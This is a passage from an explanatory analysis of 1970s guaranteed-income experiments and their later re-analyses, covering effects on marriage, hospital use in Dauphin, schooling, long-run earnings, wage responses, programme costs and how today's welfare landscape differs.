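Cain made a version of this argument in economists' terms. A guaranteed income gives couples new choices, and those who choose to live apart presumably think they will be better off. The argument is more convincing for the spouse who leaves than for the one who is left, and it does not cover the children, who have no say. Cain therefore thought that researchers should measure how much of their childhood children spend with both parents. By that measure, a temporary separation does less harm than a permanent one, and the effect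 of parents never marrying also counts. Payments to couples might encourage unmarried parents to marry, giving their children more time with both parents even if some of those marriages later ended. In the Seattle-Denver experiment, however, Tuma reported that the payments made unmarried Mexican-American mothers markedly less likely to marry.

The Manitoba survey offers some indirect evidence about the quality of marriages. Average satisfaction can rise because marriages improve or because the unhappiest couples separate and drop out of the average. Separations did not rise noticeably, so the loss of unhappy couples probably explains little of the difference. The survey does not show whether the people who did separate were better off for it.

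A separation also affects taxpayers, whether or not it is good for the couple. In the earlier example, the $3,800 plan pays the couple $1,000 while they are together and pays the wife $3,200 after they separate, so the cost more than triples.

### Paying the household or the individual

The cost rises because the plan bases payments on the income of the whole household. The husband's wages reduce the family's payment while the couple live together, but not after he leaves. A plan that pays each person separately can avoid this.

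Suppose the government replaces welfare and the household plan with a payment of $1,300 to each adult and $600 for each child, and takes 70% of each person's own earnings. A family of four with no earnings would get $3,800, as before. The husband still earns $4,000.

| | Family income together | Wife and children apart | Husband apart | Combined gain from separating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household payment | $5,000 | $3,200 | $4,000 | $2,200 |
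| Individual payments | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $0 |

The couple no longer gain anything by separating or pretending to separate. In practice, separating would leave them worse off, because they would have to pay for two homes. The independence effect remains, because the wife has money in her own name while she is married and can take $2,500 with her if she leaves.

But $2,500 is $700 less than she would get under the household plan if she left. To guarantee her $3,200, the government would have to raise the adult payment to $2,000, and a couple with two children and no earnings would then get $5,200 instead of $3,800. An individual payment large enough for a single mother to live on therefore costs much more, because couples get two full adult payments even though they save money by sharing a home.

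## Health, schooling and wellbeing

The experimenters set out to measure how a guaranteed income affected work, and their findings on health, schooling and happiness were mostly by-products. The most widely cited of these findings came decades later from Dauphin, a Manitoba town where every low-income family could claim the payments. It suggested that a guaranteed income reduces hospital admissions, but economists now dispute it.

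### Hospital admissions in Dauphin

The Dauphin questionnaires were still in boxes, so Forget (2011), in *The Town with No Poverty*, used the province's health insurance files, which from 1970 recorded almost every hospital stay and doctor's visit. She followed people who had lived in Dauphin or the surrounding municipality continuously from January 1974 to December 1978. She matched each person with three other Manitobans, nearly always of the same sex and year of birth, who had similar families and lived in similar small towns or farming districts. She left out Winnipeg, the far north and First Nations reserves because people there used hospitals differently, or because the provincial files missed some of their care. In the 1971 census, the places where the matched people lived closely resembled Dauphin in income and unemployment. The clearest difference was that 31% of Dauphin's residents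 had Ukrainian heritage, against 10% elsewhere.

Before the payments, people in Dauphin went into hospital more often than the comparison group, but by the end of the experiment the difference had disappeared. In the journal version (2011), Forget describes this as an 8.5% fall in hospital admissions relative to the comparison group, particularly for accidents, injuries and mental health. Visits to doctors for mental health problems also fell.

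That is a big change for a whole town, since only about a third of families qualified for a payment at any one time and many payments were small. Ethics rules kept Forget from seeing which families qualified. If only those families had benefited, and they normally used hospitals as much as everyone else, their admissions would have had to fall by about a quarter.

Forget's explanation is that the guarantee worked like fire insurance, which reassures even people who never claim on it. Most incomes in Dauphin depended directly or indirectly on the harvest, so many families could not know whether they would need a payment. Friends and neighbours might also have influenced each other's behaviour. If she is right about the insurance, a guaranteed income could help workers who are still employed but fear losing their jobs to automation.

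### What the comparison assumes

Evelyn Forget used difference-in-differences, measuring how the gap between Dauphin and its comparison groups changed. Riddell and Riddell did much the same for single mothers in Seattle.

The method uses the comparison group to estimate what would have happened in Dauphin without the payments. This works if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Researchers usually check whether the gap between them was steady before the payments began.

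Suppose the comparison group has 100 admissions per 1,000 people every year. The town's rate is falling by 2 a year for reasons unrelated to the payments, and it drops from 120 to 112 over the four years before they begin. If the payments have no effect, the rate will reach 104 after four years of them. A researcher who compares the gap between the town and the comparison group at the start and end of the payments will wrongly conclude that they prevented 8 admissions per 1,000. If the rate falls only to 106, the payments have raised admissions by 2 per 1,000, but the researcher will still report a fall of 6.

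### The trend before and after the payments

In *A Reanalysis of ‘The Town with No Poverty’*, the economist David Green (2021) subtracted the comparators' hospital admission rate from Dauphin's for each year from 1970 to 1985. The gap was already narrowing before the payments began, and at that pace it would have closed by about 1979 or 1980 without them. Dauphin's relative rate kept falling for seven years after the payments stopped. The largest drops came in the first year after the experiment and between 1981 and 1982, when residents no longer had the income guarantee that was supposed to improve their health.

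Forget's statistical model could not detect this. It assumed a constant gap before 1974 and a single trend from then until 1985, so it counted seven years without payments as part of the effect. Green allowed for a long-run trend and looked for an effect only from 1975 to 1978. On that basis, Dauphin's admissions were about 5% above the trend, and the draft concludes that the payments increased hospital use.

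The data are too thin for that conclusion. They consist of one gap for each of 16 years, only five of them before the main payments, and come from a single town. A doctor retiring or a ward closing could have moved the gap a few per cent off a straight line. Green is more careful in the published version (2022), where he writes that the data show a rise "if anything" and that the early trend and the short periods cast serious doubt on the data's usefulness. He firmly concludes only that Mincome does not support the claim that a guaranteed income reduces health care costs.

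In a 2022 reply in the same journal issue, Forget stands by the original finding. She argues that Green relies heavily on figures from 1974 and 1975, which were distorted because people knew about Mincome before it started. If they felt more secure once they heard money was coming, some of the benefit would have arrived early, and Green would have mistaken it for an older trend. She also questions his assumptions about how hospitals work, particularly in rural areas, and about how income affects health.

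Forget's point about the announcement weakens Green's case for a rise, because his estimate depends on a precise earlier trend, and without 1974 only four years remain to establish it. But it doesn't explain why Dauphin's relative rate kept falling after the payments ended. She had suggested in 2011 that the benefits might outlast the money, which could explain a gap that stayed closed, but hardly one that kept changing in the same direction. She also told Green that the later figures might be less reliable, because they follow only people who stayed in Dauphin through 1978, and these people may have become less typical of the town. Green reports that dropping the years after 1979 did not change his conclusions.

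Hospital practice could even count against the original finding. Forget noted in 2011 that Dauphin had a fairly new hospital, which may have encouraged doctors to admit more patients. If that effect wore off during the 1970s, Dauphin's admission rate would have fallen towards those of the other towns with or without the payments.

Hospital admissions in Dauphin fell relative to similar places, but we can't tell from the records whether the guaranteed income was the reason. Green's draft lists Widerquist among those who have cited the fall as a saving that could help pay for a basic income. This evidence doesn't justify subtracting 8.5% of hospital costs from the price of a national programme.

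### Hospital use is not the same as health

Even a reliable figure for admissions would be hard to interpret. A farmhand with a hernia may put off an operation because he cannot afford a month without wages. With a guaranteed income he can take the time off, so admissions go up while his health improves. Green offers this as a possible reason for the rise in admissions in his draft. Admissions for injuries are a better guide to health, since few people can postpone treatment for a broken leg, but Green re-analysed only total admissions.

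Birth weight is an even better indicator, because it measures health directly and people don't choose it. Forget found no difference between Dauphin and the comparison group in the share of babies who were underweight, small for their stage of pregnancy, or at risk because they were very small or very large. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because there were few births, both groups had free prenatal care, and poor families in farming districts could usually get enough to eat.

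In Gary, where poverty was urban and medical care was not free for everyone, a 1979 study by Barbara Kehrer and Charles Wolin found that among the mothers at highest risk, those offered the payments had significantly fewer underweight babies. Katharine Bradbury, an economist who reviewed the health findings for Munnell's conference volume, reports that the two groups of mothers had received similar prenatal care. The researchers therefore guessed that better food was responsible, but they had no data on what the mothers ate.

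The often-cited Gary result applies only to a high-risk subgroup of the mothers offered the payments. The much larger Seattle-Denver experiment found no significant effect on birth weight. Gary also failed Riddell and Riddell's balance tests, so something other than the payments may have caused the later difference between the babies.

Only the rural experiment studied nutrition directly. In North Carolina, where diets were noticeably poorer to begin with, families offered the payments consumed more of nine of the ten nutrients researchers checked, and the small improvement seemed to grow over time. In Iowa, the payments had no visible effect. Plausibly, families who lacked food spent the extra money on it, while better-fed families bought other things. But only one of the two sites showed a benefit, and the researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the data.

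Other signs of better health were scarce. According to Bradbury, recipients in the American experiments did not use more medical care overall, and their health did not measurably improve. Some families in New Jersey switched from hospitals and clinics to private doctors, and recipients in Seattle and Denver spent slightly more on care. Researchers usually could not adjust for differences in health insurance, which might have hidden an effect. Payments made no difference to psychological distress in New Jersey. They made no overall difference in Seattle and Denver either, although a few subgroups there were slightly more distressed than their controls.

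### Staying in school

A guaranteed income makes it cheaper for a teenager to stay in school. If a 17-year-old could leave and earn $6,000 a year, staying costs the family $6,000 without the plan. Under a plan that takes back 50% of earnings, the job would reduce the family's payment by $3,000, so staying costs the family $3,000.

Several studies found that teenagers got more schooling. In New Jersey, teenagers on the middling plans were more likely to finish high school, and 18- and 19-year-olds completed about half a year more schooling over the three years. The Seattle-Denver final report found no rise in attendance, but Steven Venti and David Wise estimated an 11% increase when they re-analysed the data in 1984. Eric Hanushek, who reviewed the schooling research for Munnell, concluded that young people added about as much schooling as they cut from work. If so, the large fall in their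 working hours is less worrying than it first looks.

The Seattle-Denver figure is hard to assess. Venti and Wise found that young people responded much more in Seattle, where the groups were unbalanced, than in Denver. But the Seattle families who were offered payments started out poorer, which would normally mean fewer children in school, so the imbalance doesn't obviously explain the result.

Hanushek also warned that a permanent programme might have a smaller effect than a temporary one. Both would lower the cost of staying in school by the same amount, but a permanent programme might also reduce the reward. If a high school diploma raises someone's pay by $4,000 a year and the programme takes back half of that, they gain only $2,000 a year until they earn enough to leave the programme. A three-year experiment ended too early to reduce the reward in this way.

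In Dauphin, Forget used enrolment figures from the provincial education department. During the payments, grade 11 pupils seemed more likely to continue to grade 12, the final year, than pupils in Winnipeg or the rest of rural Manitoba. Before and after the payments, they were less likely to continue than Winnipeg pupils and about as likely as other rural pupils. The change appeared when the money started and disappeared when it stopped. The hospital data lack this pattern, so the enrolment finding is the more persuasive of the two from Dauphin, though it has attracted less attention. It is still only suggestive, because Forget had totals for the whole town, not records of individual pupils, and the numbers were small. A town of 10,000 has perhaps 200 children in each grade, so a dozen families could shift the figure noticeably.

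### Test scores

Researchers collected school records in Iowa, North Carolina and Gary, Indiana, and compared children in families offered payments with control children who had similar backgrounds and earlier results. In North Carolina, children in the lower grades did better than the control children, missed fewer days and got better marks for conduct. In Gary, scores improved among children whose families had been in the experiment for three or four years. The researchers found no effect in Iowa.

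With so many comparisons, some were likely to look significant by chance. The researchers examined three measures in Gary (reading scores, average grades and absences) and the same three plus conduct marks in each of the two rural states, 11 in all. If they tested each measure separately for younger and older children, they ran 22 tests. At the usual 5% standard, about one would come out significant even if the payments did nothing.

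North Carolina had several such results, more than one would expect from chance if the tests were independent. But the same children supplied all the measures, so in such a small experiment, chance differences between the groups of families could have improved all the results at once.

Hanushek thought readers should discount the test results because earlier research had linked children's achievement to attitudes and habits at home, which a few years of extra income seemed unlikely to change. The usual explanation for the gains was that parents who worked less had more time for their children, but researchers found no connection between parents' hours and children's scores. The better nutrition in North Carolina is another possible explanation, and the researchers also pointed to the greater deprivation there, but nobody tested either idea directly.

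### Homes, moves and household spending

In Gary, 23% of the families offered payments owned their homes at the start and 34% did three years later. Control families were buying homes too, so researchers attributed 4 to 6 points of the 11-point rise to the payments. They found a similar effect in Seattle and Denver. In New Jersey the evidence was mixed, and an apparent effect disappeared when one researcher analysed each ethnic group separately.

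Hanushek suspected that families were bringing forward home purchases they would have made anyway, since three years of payments could cover a deposit but not a mortgage. In Gary, husbands offered payments were also more likely to have jobs already than husbands who were not, which may explain some of the difference in home buying because banks prefer to lend to people with jobs.

Families that rented spent little of the extra money on better housing. Hanushek combined these experiments with separate trials of housing allowances and estimated that a lasting 10% rise in income increased spending on rent by 2 to 3% in the short run and about 5% in the long run. Economists had expected an increase closer to 10%.

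Otherwise, families mostly bought more of what they already bought. Bradbury concluded that the experiments contradicted two extreme predictions set out by the economist William Baumol, an early reviewer of the New Jersey results. One was that recipients would waste the money on drink, drugs and gambling, and the other was that financial security would give them middle-class habits and ambitions. The spending surveys were poor and could have missed small changes, but they would probably have picked up a general rush to buy luxuries.

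Families in Seattle and Denver could keep their payments if they left the area, and those offered the payments moved away at a rate nearly 50% higher than that of control families. They tended to choose places with milder weather. The take-back rate may explain this, because a family that moves for higher wages loses part of the gain through a smaller payment, while a family that moves for better weather loses nothing. A guaranteed income might therefore help displaced workers leave a declining town, but they might not move to the places with the best-paid jobs.

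Robert Michael, who also reviewed these studies for Munnell, called the findings on topics other than work and marriage "mixed, often puzzling and inconsistent." He blamed the experiments' design. The experiments were so expensive and politically exposed that staff resisted spending time or money on studying anything except the effect on work. The findings on births are typical. In Seattle and Denver, fertility fell among white couples on the five-year plans, rose among Hispanic couples on the three-year plans and did not change significantly among Black couples. No theory predicted that combination. Forget found no rise in births in Dauphin.

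### Happiness and churchgoing in Winnipeg

Mincome's interviewers in Winnipeg asked people how happy they were, on a four-step scale from "very happy" to "not happy at all," and how often they went to worship services. Riddell and Riddell recovered these answers, along with those on marital satisfaction. The Winnipeg comparison was randomised, unlike the Dauphin study.

| | Control group | Change with the offer | Margin of error |
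|---|---|---|---|
| Wives who were happy | 85% | +5 points | +0.5 to +9 |
| Husbands who were happy | 80% | +5 points | +0.5 to +10 |
| Wives' church visits | 4.8 | +1.0 | +0.5 to +1.5 |
| Husbands' church visits | 4.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 to +0.5 |

The increase in happiness is modest and only just distinguishable from chance, but it is almost the same for wives and husbands. The answers come from 766 wives and 679 husbands, many of whom answered more than once. Interviewers first asked the question after the payments had begun, so researchers cannot check whether the treatment and control groups were equally happy beforehand, as they could for marital satisfaction. The groups were alike in the other ways that Riddell and Riddell tested. The finding is slightly at odds with the American studies, which found no change in distress, but a payment might well make ordinary life more pleasant without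 relieving serious distress.

Wives offered the payments went to church about 20% more often, while husbands' attendance hardly changed. Riddell and Riddell take this as a sign that women used some of the time freed from work to socialize. Church attendance was the only social activity in the survey, but it was a reasonable choice for the time, since 50 to 60% of Canadians of the same generations still attended at least monthly in 1985.

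The churchgoing figures have problems that the happiness figures do not. The analysis includes only 374 wives and 345 husbands, about half as many as for happiness, although the same interviews covered both questions. The units are also unclear. Interviewers recorded attendance on a six-step scale, with 6 meaning more than once a week. The averages in the table are presumably counts of visits instead, because as positions on that scale they would mean that nearly every wife offered the payments went more than once a week. Riddell and Riddell do not give the period for these counts. The figures also do not show whether a woman who goes to church more often is looking for company or is simply more religious.

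## From small temporary trials to a permanent national programme

Nearly all the families in the experiments knew their payments would stop after three or five years, and outside Dauphin few of their neighbours were getting any. Under a permanent national programme, people could plan their whole working lives around the money, and employers would hire from a workforce that had it. Either difference could make people respond more or less strongly than they did in the trials.

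### Why a short payment can mislead in both directions

Like Watts, Burtless thinks a short trial can exaggerate the fall in work, because it offers "a sale on leisure." The parent in the earlier example earns $10 an hour and keeps $5 while the plan lasts. An hour off costs the family $5 during the experiment and $10 afterwards, so a parent who wants a few months at home with a baby saves money by taking them before the payments stop. Under a permanent plan, an hour off would always cost $5.

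The smaller total paid in a short trial has the opposite effect. If the parent's hours don't change, the family receives $6,000 a year, or $18,000 over three years. A parent with 30 working years left who spread that sum evenly would have $600 more to spend each year, ignoring interest. A permanent plan would add the full $6,000 each year. This tenfold larger gain would allow the parent to take more time off, so a short trial understates the income effect. The difference is smaller for families who cannot save and so spend the money as it arrives.

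People may also keep a job during a trial because they will need it when the payments stop. A worker who leaves a $20,000 job and later finds only an $18,000 one loses $2,000 a year for as long as the gap lasts. The same worker might take that risk if the payments were permanent. Some people who would like to work less also need time to arrange it, and a three-year trial may end before they do.

Which of these biases is larger depends on the plan. A high take-back rate means that people give up much less income than usual by taking time off during the trial, and a high guarantee widens the gap between what they receive over three years and what they would receive over a lifetime. Burtless and David Greenberg found in 1982 that people on the three-year plans in Seattle and Denver reacted more strongly to the take-back rate than people on the five-year plans, as one would expect if people move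 time off into the trial period. Burtless concludes that the experiments probably understated the permanent response to a plan with a guarantee near the poverty line and a take-back rate of 50% or less. He is less sure about plans with a low guarantee and a high take-back rate.

### Three, five and twenty years

Only the Seattle-Denver experiment could test this, because it had both three-year and five-year plans. The table shows how much working hours fell in each group, according to estimates by Robins and West that Burtless reports.

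| | Three-year plans, second year | Five-year plans, at the peak | When the peak came | Time to reach 90% of the full response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands | −7% | −13% | years 3 and 4 | 2.4 years |
| Wives | −14% | −27% | years 4 and 5 | 3.6 years |
| Single mothers | −13% | −32% | year 5 | 4.5 years |

The five-year figures are about twice as large or more, partly because they come from later in the experiment, when people had had more time to adjust. When Robins and West compared the groups at the same date, such as two years after enrolment, husbands and wives on the five-year plans had still cut their work substantially more, but single mothers had not. Among couples, a longer guarantee therefore seems to have led to a larger cut in work, which contradicts Watts's expectation that a permanent programme would reduce work by less than a short one.

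The trend doesn't justify predicting that a lifetime payment would double the response again, because the five-year families also knew that their money would stop. The estimates combine Seattle with Denver, although the Seattle groups failed the balance test. The 32% figure for single mothers is especially shaky because Seattle's five-year programme included so few of them.

*The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (Price and Song, 2017) reports that, partway through the experiment, the organisers told about 150 Denver families that their payments would last twenty years, but the payments stopped long before then. In 1984, Robins compared these families with the others and found few significant differences.

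We can learn very little about permanent payments from that result. If yearly hours vary as much from person to person as in the earlier calculation for New Jersey, a comparison of 150 people with 1,000 others has a margin of error of about 155 hours either way, nearly as large as the whole fall of 164 hours among husbands in Seattle-Denver. Researchers might have struggled to tell even if the twenty-year families had responded twice as strongly as everyone else. We also don't know whether the families believed the promise. Those who doubted it would have behaved as if they were on a short plan. The payments did stop early, so nobody could observe what people do in the tenth or fifteenth year of a guaranteed income.

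### Price and Song's follow-up after four decades

The Seattle and Denver families provide a different kind of long-run evidence. David Price, an economist then at Princeton, and Jae Song of the Social Security Administration used government records to trace them after the payments stopped, up to 2013.

No surviving data set includes the participants' names, but the public files list each person's sex, date of birth and relation to the rest of the family. Suppose a mother had a daughter on 3 March 1961 and sons on 9 July 1963 and 20 May 1966. Very few mothers share that pattern, so if birth records show one who does, she is almost certainly the woman in the experiment. Price and Song found 45% of the parents and 59% of the children this way. To estimate how many matches were wrong, they shifted all the birthdays by a fixed number of days and searched again, since any match to these imaginary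 families had to be an accident. They estimate that about 5% of the matched parents and 1% of the matched children are the wrong people. Families with only one child had no pattern to match, so the study leaves them out.

The 2017 draft and Price and Song's *Online Appendix for "The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance"* (2025) give the same main estimates, and the appendix also gives results for Denver alone. Earnings are in 2013 dollars and cover the years from 1978 onward when a parent was between 20 and 60.

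| Parents | Average | Change with the offer, both cities | Margin of error | Change with the offer, Denver | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked in a given year | 71% | −3.3 points | −6.0 to −0.6 | −2.9 points | −6.5 to +0.7 |
| Annual earnings | $23,748 | −$1,761 | −$3,360 to −$160 | −$1,765 | −$3,730 to +$200 |
| Ever applied for disability benefits | 32% | +6.3 points | +2.4 to +10.2 | +5.6 points | +0.1 to +11.1 |
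| Ever received disability benefits | 25% | +2.2 points | −1.6 to +5.9 | +1.0 point | −4.2 to +6.2 |

The Denver estimates are close to those for both cities together, so the poor match between the Seattle groups did not cause the result. But the Denver sample is too small to establish the result on its own. The fall in earnings there could be due to chance, and the rise in disability applications is only just statistically significant.

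Another check weakens the findings. The matching used children born after the experiment began, so if the payments affected how many children people had, they could also have affected which participants were matched. When Price and Song ignored those later births, the rise in disability applications shrank to 4.1 points and the fall in earnings to about $1,600, and neither was clearly distinguishable from chance. A long-term loss of earnings is therefore a serious possibility, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that couples worked less during the payments.

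In the two years after the payments stopped, people who had been offered them worked and earned about as much as the control group. An earnings gap opened much later, and was about $2,000 a year wider between the ages of 50 and 60 than before 50. Price and Song think some people retired earlier. Only 12% of the parents had reached 50 by the fifth year of the experiment, so the original researchers could not have seen this.

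Savings cannot explain why parents would retire earlier, because even a family that saved every payment could not have replaced the earnings it lost. For every extra dollar of benefits, parents earned $3.04 less over their working lives, with future earnings discounted at 3% a year. They lost 64 cents of that during the experiment and $2.40 afterwards. Cesarini and colleagues estimated that lottery winners, whose winnings have no take-back rate, lost about 11 cents for each dollar won.

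Worse jobs are a more plausible explanation. The 2017 draft found no sign that people offered the payments changed occupation more often. Later versions examined the kind of work they moved into, and in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, Price and Song (2018) described the losses as "possibly driven by occupational changes." The 2025 appendix shows that after the three-year plans ended, people who had been on them were in more repetitive jobs that required less reasoning and mathematics. The difference was clearest among those who had been out of work or badly paid before the experiment, whose new jobs were also physically harder. A person in such a job may well have to stop working at 55 and apply for disability benefits when an office worker would carry on. But Price and Song ran many comparisons of this kind, so some differences could be due to chance, and a link between these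 jobs and retirement decades later is still an inference.

The surveys give little support to the idea that the payments weakened people's belief in work. Answers differed clearly on only one of sixteen questions about whether men or women should have jobs. Men offered the payments were more likely to agree that a man who could work full time but doesn't loses his family's respect. They answered about nine months after enrolling, on average, so their views may have changed later.

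Women who were single when the experiment began may account for most of the lost earnings. They earned about $4,900 a year less, compared with $1,600 less for men and $800 less for married women, and only the drop for single women is statistically significant. This result fits the original finding that single mothers were still working less after the payments ended. It is harder to reconcile with Riddell and Riddell, who found no convincing evidence that single mothers worked less during the payments.

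Price and Song studied the children as adults and found no overall effect on them. Those whose parents had received the offer earned $356 a year less than the others, with a margin of error from a loss of about $1,500 to a gain of about $820. They applied for disability benefits at almost the same rate. The effects in Denver alone were also close to zero. These results do not support the hope that a few years of cash would improve poor children's prospects, or the fear that it would teach them to live on benefits.

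However, a longer plan may have done some harm. Children whose families had the five-year plans were 3.4 percentage points less likely to work in a given year than children on the three-year plans, and 3.9 points more likely to apply for disability benefits. Their parents were 7.9 points more likely to apply than parents on the three-year plans, although both groups of parents earned about the same. Price and Song advise caution about the children's results because the two tested so many subgroups.

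Even if all these effects are real, they come from a payment that ended. If people ended up worse off because they had to find new jobs in a hurry when the money stopped, a permanent programme would avoid that harm, but it would make the harm worse if the cause was skills and seniority lost during time away from work. The answer matters especially for displaced workers, because economists have found that layoffs alone can reduce earnings for many years.

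### How wages might respond

Price and Song point out that the experiment covered only a few thousand of the millions of people living around Seattle and Denver. It therefore could not test Widerquist's argument that a national programme would push up wages and draw some people back to work. A little algebra shows how much difference higher wages could make.

It takes two elasticities. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which employers cut the hours they want when wages rise by 1%. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which workers increase the hours they offer. Suppose that at the old wage the programme would cut hours by *c* per cent, and that wages then rise by *w* per cent. Employers now want fewer hours, by demand elasticity × *w*. Workers offer fewer hours by *c*, minus the supply elasticity × *w* that higher pay brings back. Wages stop rising when the two are equal:

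demand elasticity × *w* = *c* − supply elasticity × *w*

which gives

wage rise = *c* ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

final fall in hours = *c* × demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

If the initial fall in hours is 5%, the demand elasticity 0.5 and the supply elasticity 0.3, wages rise by about 6.3%, offsetting more than a third of the fall and leaving hours 3.1% lower. The table shows how the result changes with other numbers, all chosen for illustration.

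| Initial fall in hours | Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity | Wage rise | Final fall in hours | Change in total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 6.3% | 3.1% | +2.9% |
| 5% | 2 | 0.3 | 2.2% | 4.3% | −2.3% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | 10% | 5% | +4.5% |
| 1.6% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2% | 1% | +1% |

Widerquist's argument fails if the supply elasticity is zero. Wages then rise by 10%, but nobody works more in response, and the full 5% is lost. This could happen if the income effect of a raise cancelled out the substitution effect, which encourages work. In *Basic Income in a Small Town*, Calnitsky and Latner think the substitution effect may be stronger among the lowest paid, who would be most affected by a guaranteed income.

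The argument is also weak if employers can easily manage with fewer workers. With a demand elasticity of 2, wages hardly rise and most of the fall in hours remains. Cheap machines that do the same work would raise this elasticity.

The last row of the table uses an estimate from Moffitt, who put the response to a national negative income tax at 4.5% among eligible people and 1.6% across the whole workforce, because most workers would earn too much to take part. The 4.5% figure is the one to compare with the experiments, which enrolled mainly people who could qualify, while the 1.6% figure better describes the effect on the country's total labour supply.

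Low-paid workers' wages would probably rise by between 2% and 5.6%, depending on how easily employers can replace them with other workers. If employers could replace any worker with any other, the 1.6% fall would spread over the whole labour market and pay would rise by about 2%. But a nursing home that is short of cleaners cannot hire accountants instead. If low-paid workers form a separate market, the initial fall there is closer to 4.5%, and with the same elasticities their wages would rise by about 5.6%. Workers who get no payment from the programme would also get the raise.

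### Dauphin as a test of scale

Researchers could look for such effects only in Dauphin, the saturation site. David Calnitsky, a sociologist at the University of Manitoba, and Jonathan Latner used previously unanalysed payment records. Mincome had also enrolled families scattered across other Manitoba towns, some on the same plan as Dauphin and some as controls. Calnitsky and Latner compared how often each group had any wages in a given month, during the two years before the payments and the three years of the programme.

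| | Before | During | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dauphin (147 households) | 75.3% | 60.6% | −14.7 points |
| Scattered households on the same plan (45) | 78.0% | 66.4% | −11.6 points |
| Scattered control households (100) | 79.0% | 75.7% | −3.4 points |

Participation in work fell by 11.3 percentage points more in Dauphin than in the control group. It fell by 3.1 points more in Dauphin than among scattered households on the same plan, who had few neighbours receiving the payments. Calnitsky and Latner call this 3.1-point difference the community effect, and it makes up nearly 30% of the total difference.

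They suspect that stopping work becomes more acceptable when other people are doing it. In a 1976 survey of participants, 93% said they had never felt embarrassed around people who were not on Mincome, and a few had joined because friends or relatives had. One young husband signed up with his family because "everybody else was." Of the 322 people who explained why they had joined, 35 gave a reason that suggested less work, such as illness, study, caring for family or being unable to find a job. None said they simply wanted time off, though people might be reluctant to admit that in a survey.

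We cannot tell from the 3.1 points how wages responded, because they would combine the effect of any rise in pay in Dauphin with the effect of changes in attitudes, and the two may have pushed in opposite directions. Local employers noticed the programme, and the Chamber of Commerce invited the programme's operations director to a meeting to answer criticisms. But their reaction to a programme for a few hundred families in a farming town is a poor guide to what employers across a country would do.

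The estimate is also much less certain than it looks. Calnitsky and Latner treat the 3.1 points as weakly significant, by a looser standard than the usual 5%. Their margins of error match those obtained by counting each month as if it came from a different household. But someone without a job in March is usually without one in April too, so 36 months of records from one household contain far less information than one month from each of 36 households. If each household instead counted once, and the share of months with wages typically varied by 40 points up or down from one household to another, the margin of error for the community effect would be about 13 points either way. Even the total effect of 11.3 points would only just exceed its margin of 10.

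The sample would also exaggerate the fall in participation, because the Dauphin households had all chosen to join and had stayed until the end, and families who expected to work less had the most to gain from joining. In Dauphin, 39% of households had a head over 50, compared with 13% of the controls, so more of them were likely to retire during those years anyway. Retirement does not explain the whole fall, because participation fell by even more among the under-30s, by 18.6 points relative to the controls, though that figure comes from fewer than 30 young households in Dauphin.

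Census figures offer some independent support. Adjusted for age, men in Dauphin were about as likely to be in the labour force as other rural Manitobans in 1971 and 1981, but less likely in 1976, during the payments. There was no such gap for women. With data from only one town and one census year during the payments, we can't tell whether the gap was caused by the payments or by something else, such as a bad harvest or a local closure.

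The 11.3 points also do not measure the effect on the whole town, because only about a fifth of residents ever took part in the experiment. If the others did not change their behaviour, labour market participation across Dauphin fell by about 2 points.

### How much reduced work adds to the cost

Hollister expected reduced work to add about 25% to the cost of a national programme. Burtless calculated a larger figure for couples in Seattle and Denver. These couples received $2,700 a year more than ordinary welfare would have paid them, and earned almost $1,800 less. Payments fell by an average of about 50 cents for each dollar earned, so the lost earnings added $900 to what the couples received. If they had worked as before, the programme would have cost $1,800 more than welfare, so reduced work raised that extra cost by 50%.

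The estimates range from a quarter to a half mainly because they are for different plans and people. In the earlier example, with a guarantee of $16,000 and a 50% take-back rate, a family earning $20,000 receives $6,000. If its earnings fall by 5%, its payment rises by $500, or 8%. A family earning $28,000 receives $2,000, and the same 5% fall raises its payment by $700, or 35%. Plans that reach well up the income scale, as Seattle-Denver's did, include many families with small payments, which can rise by a large percentage when earnings fall.

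Unreported earnings make it hard to say how much better off the families were. In the survey data, the offer raised a family's after-tax income by only $640 a year in 2013 dollars, although it brought in an extra $2,700 of benefits for each adult. When Price and Song adjusted for the hidden earnings that Greenberg and Halsey had detected, the gain was about $2,000. Taxpayers spent the same amount under both estimates, but under the second, much more of the money reduced poverty.

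All these figures assume that wages stay the same. If the elasticity of labour demand is below 1, wages rise by a larger percentage than hours fall, so total pay goes up. With the numbers in the first row of the wage table, average earnings would rise from $20,000 to about $20,600, and the average payment would fall by about $300 instead of rising by $500. Employers and their customers would pay the difference. With an elasticity of 2, earnings would fall and the payment would rise by about $230. Whether reduced work makes a national programme more expensive could therefore depend on how employers respond, which no experiment measured.

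The later loss of earnings that Price and Song found would add a cost that the early estimates could not have included. With future earnings discounted at 3% a year, participants lost $2.40 in earnings after the experiment for every dollar of benefits. If the government collects 20 cents in tax on each dollar earned, that loss would cost it another 48 cents per dollar of benefits. At a discount rate of 10%, the later loss is 87 cents and the lost tax is 17 cents.

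## Whether recent cash trials repeat the 1970s results

During the 1970s experiments, most American wives had no paid job, and a poor single mother could claim welfare with few conditions. Both have since changed. Researchers in the United States and Germany have run new trials of cash payments since 2017, and the results help test whether the old estimates still predict what people do.

### What changed in fifty years

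In 1970, a little over 40% of American women aged 16 or over had a job or were looking for one. The share peaked at 60% in 1999 and has since fallen a few points. Economists in the 1970s thought of many wives as second earners who moved in and out of work easily, which was consistent with the large percentage falls in wives' hours in the experiments. A woman who has worked steadily since leaving school has more to lose from a break, so her response to extra money may be closer to that of the husbands in the experiments.

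With more mothers working, more families also pay for childcare. Suppose a mother earns $15 an hour and pays $6 an hour for care, leaving her $9. Extra cash might help her pay nursery fees and take a job, or it might let her give up a job that brings in so little, and it is unclear from theory which is more likely.

The welfare system has changed most. In 1996 Congress replaced Aid to Families with Dependent Children with a programme with time limits and work requirements. Landry (2024) points out in *Guaranteed Income In The Wild* that the United States now attaches work conditions to almost all cash aid. For the lowest earners, the Earned Income Tax Credit grows as their wages rise, so a parent who stops working can lose the credit as well as the wages.

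Some single mothers in Denver and Manitoba worked more because the experimental payment replaced welfare that fell by most or all of what they earned. Few American mothers receive that kind of welfare now, so a new trial is unlikely to produce the same increase in work.

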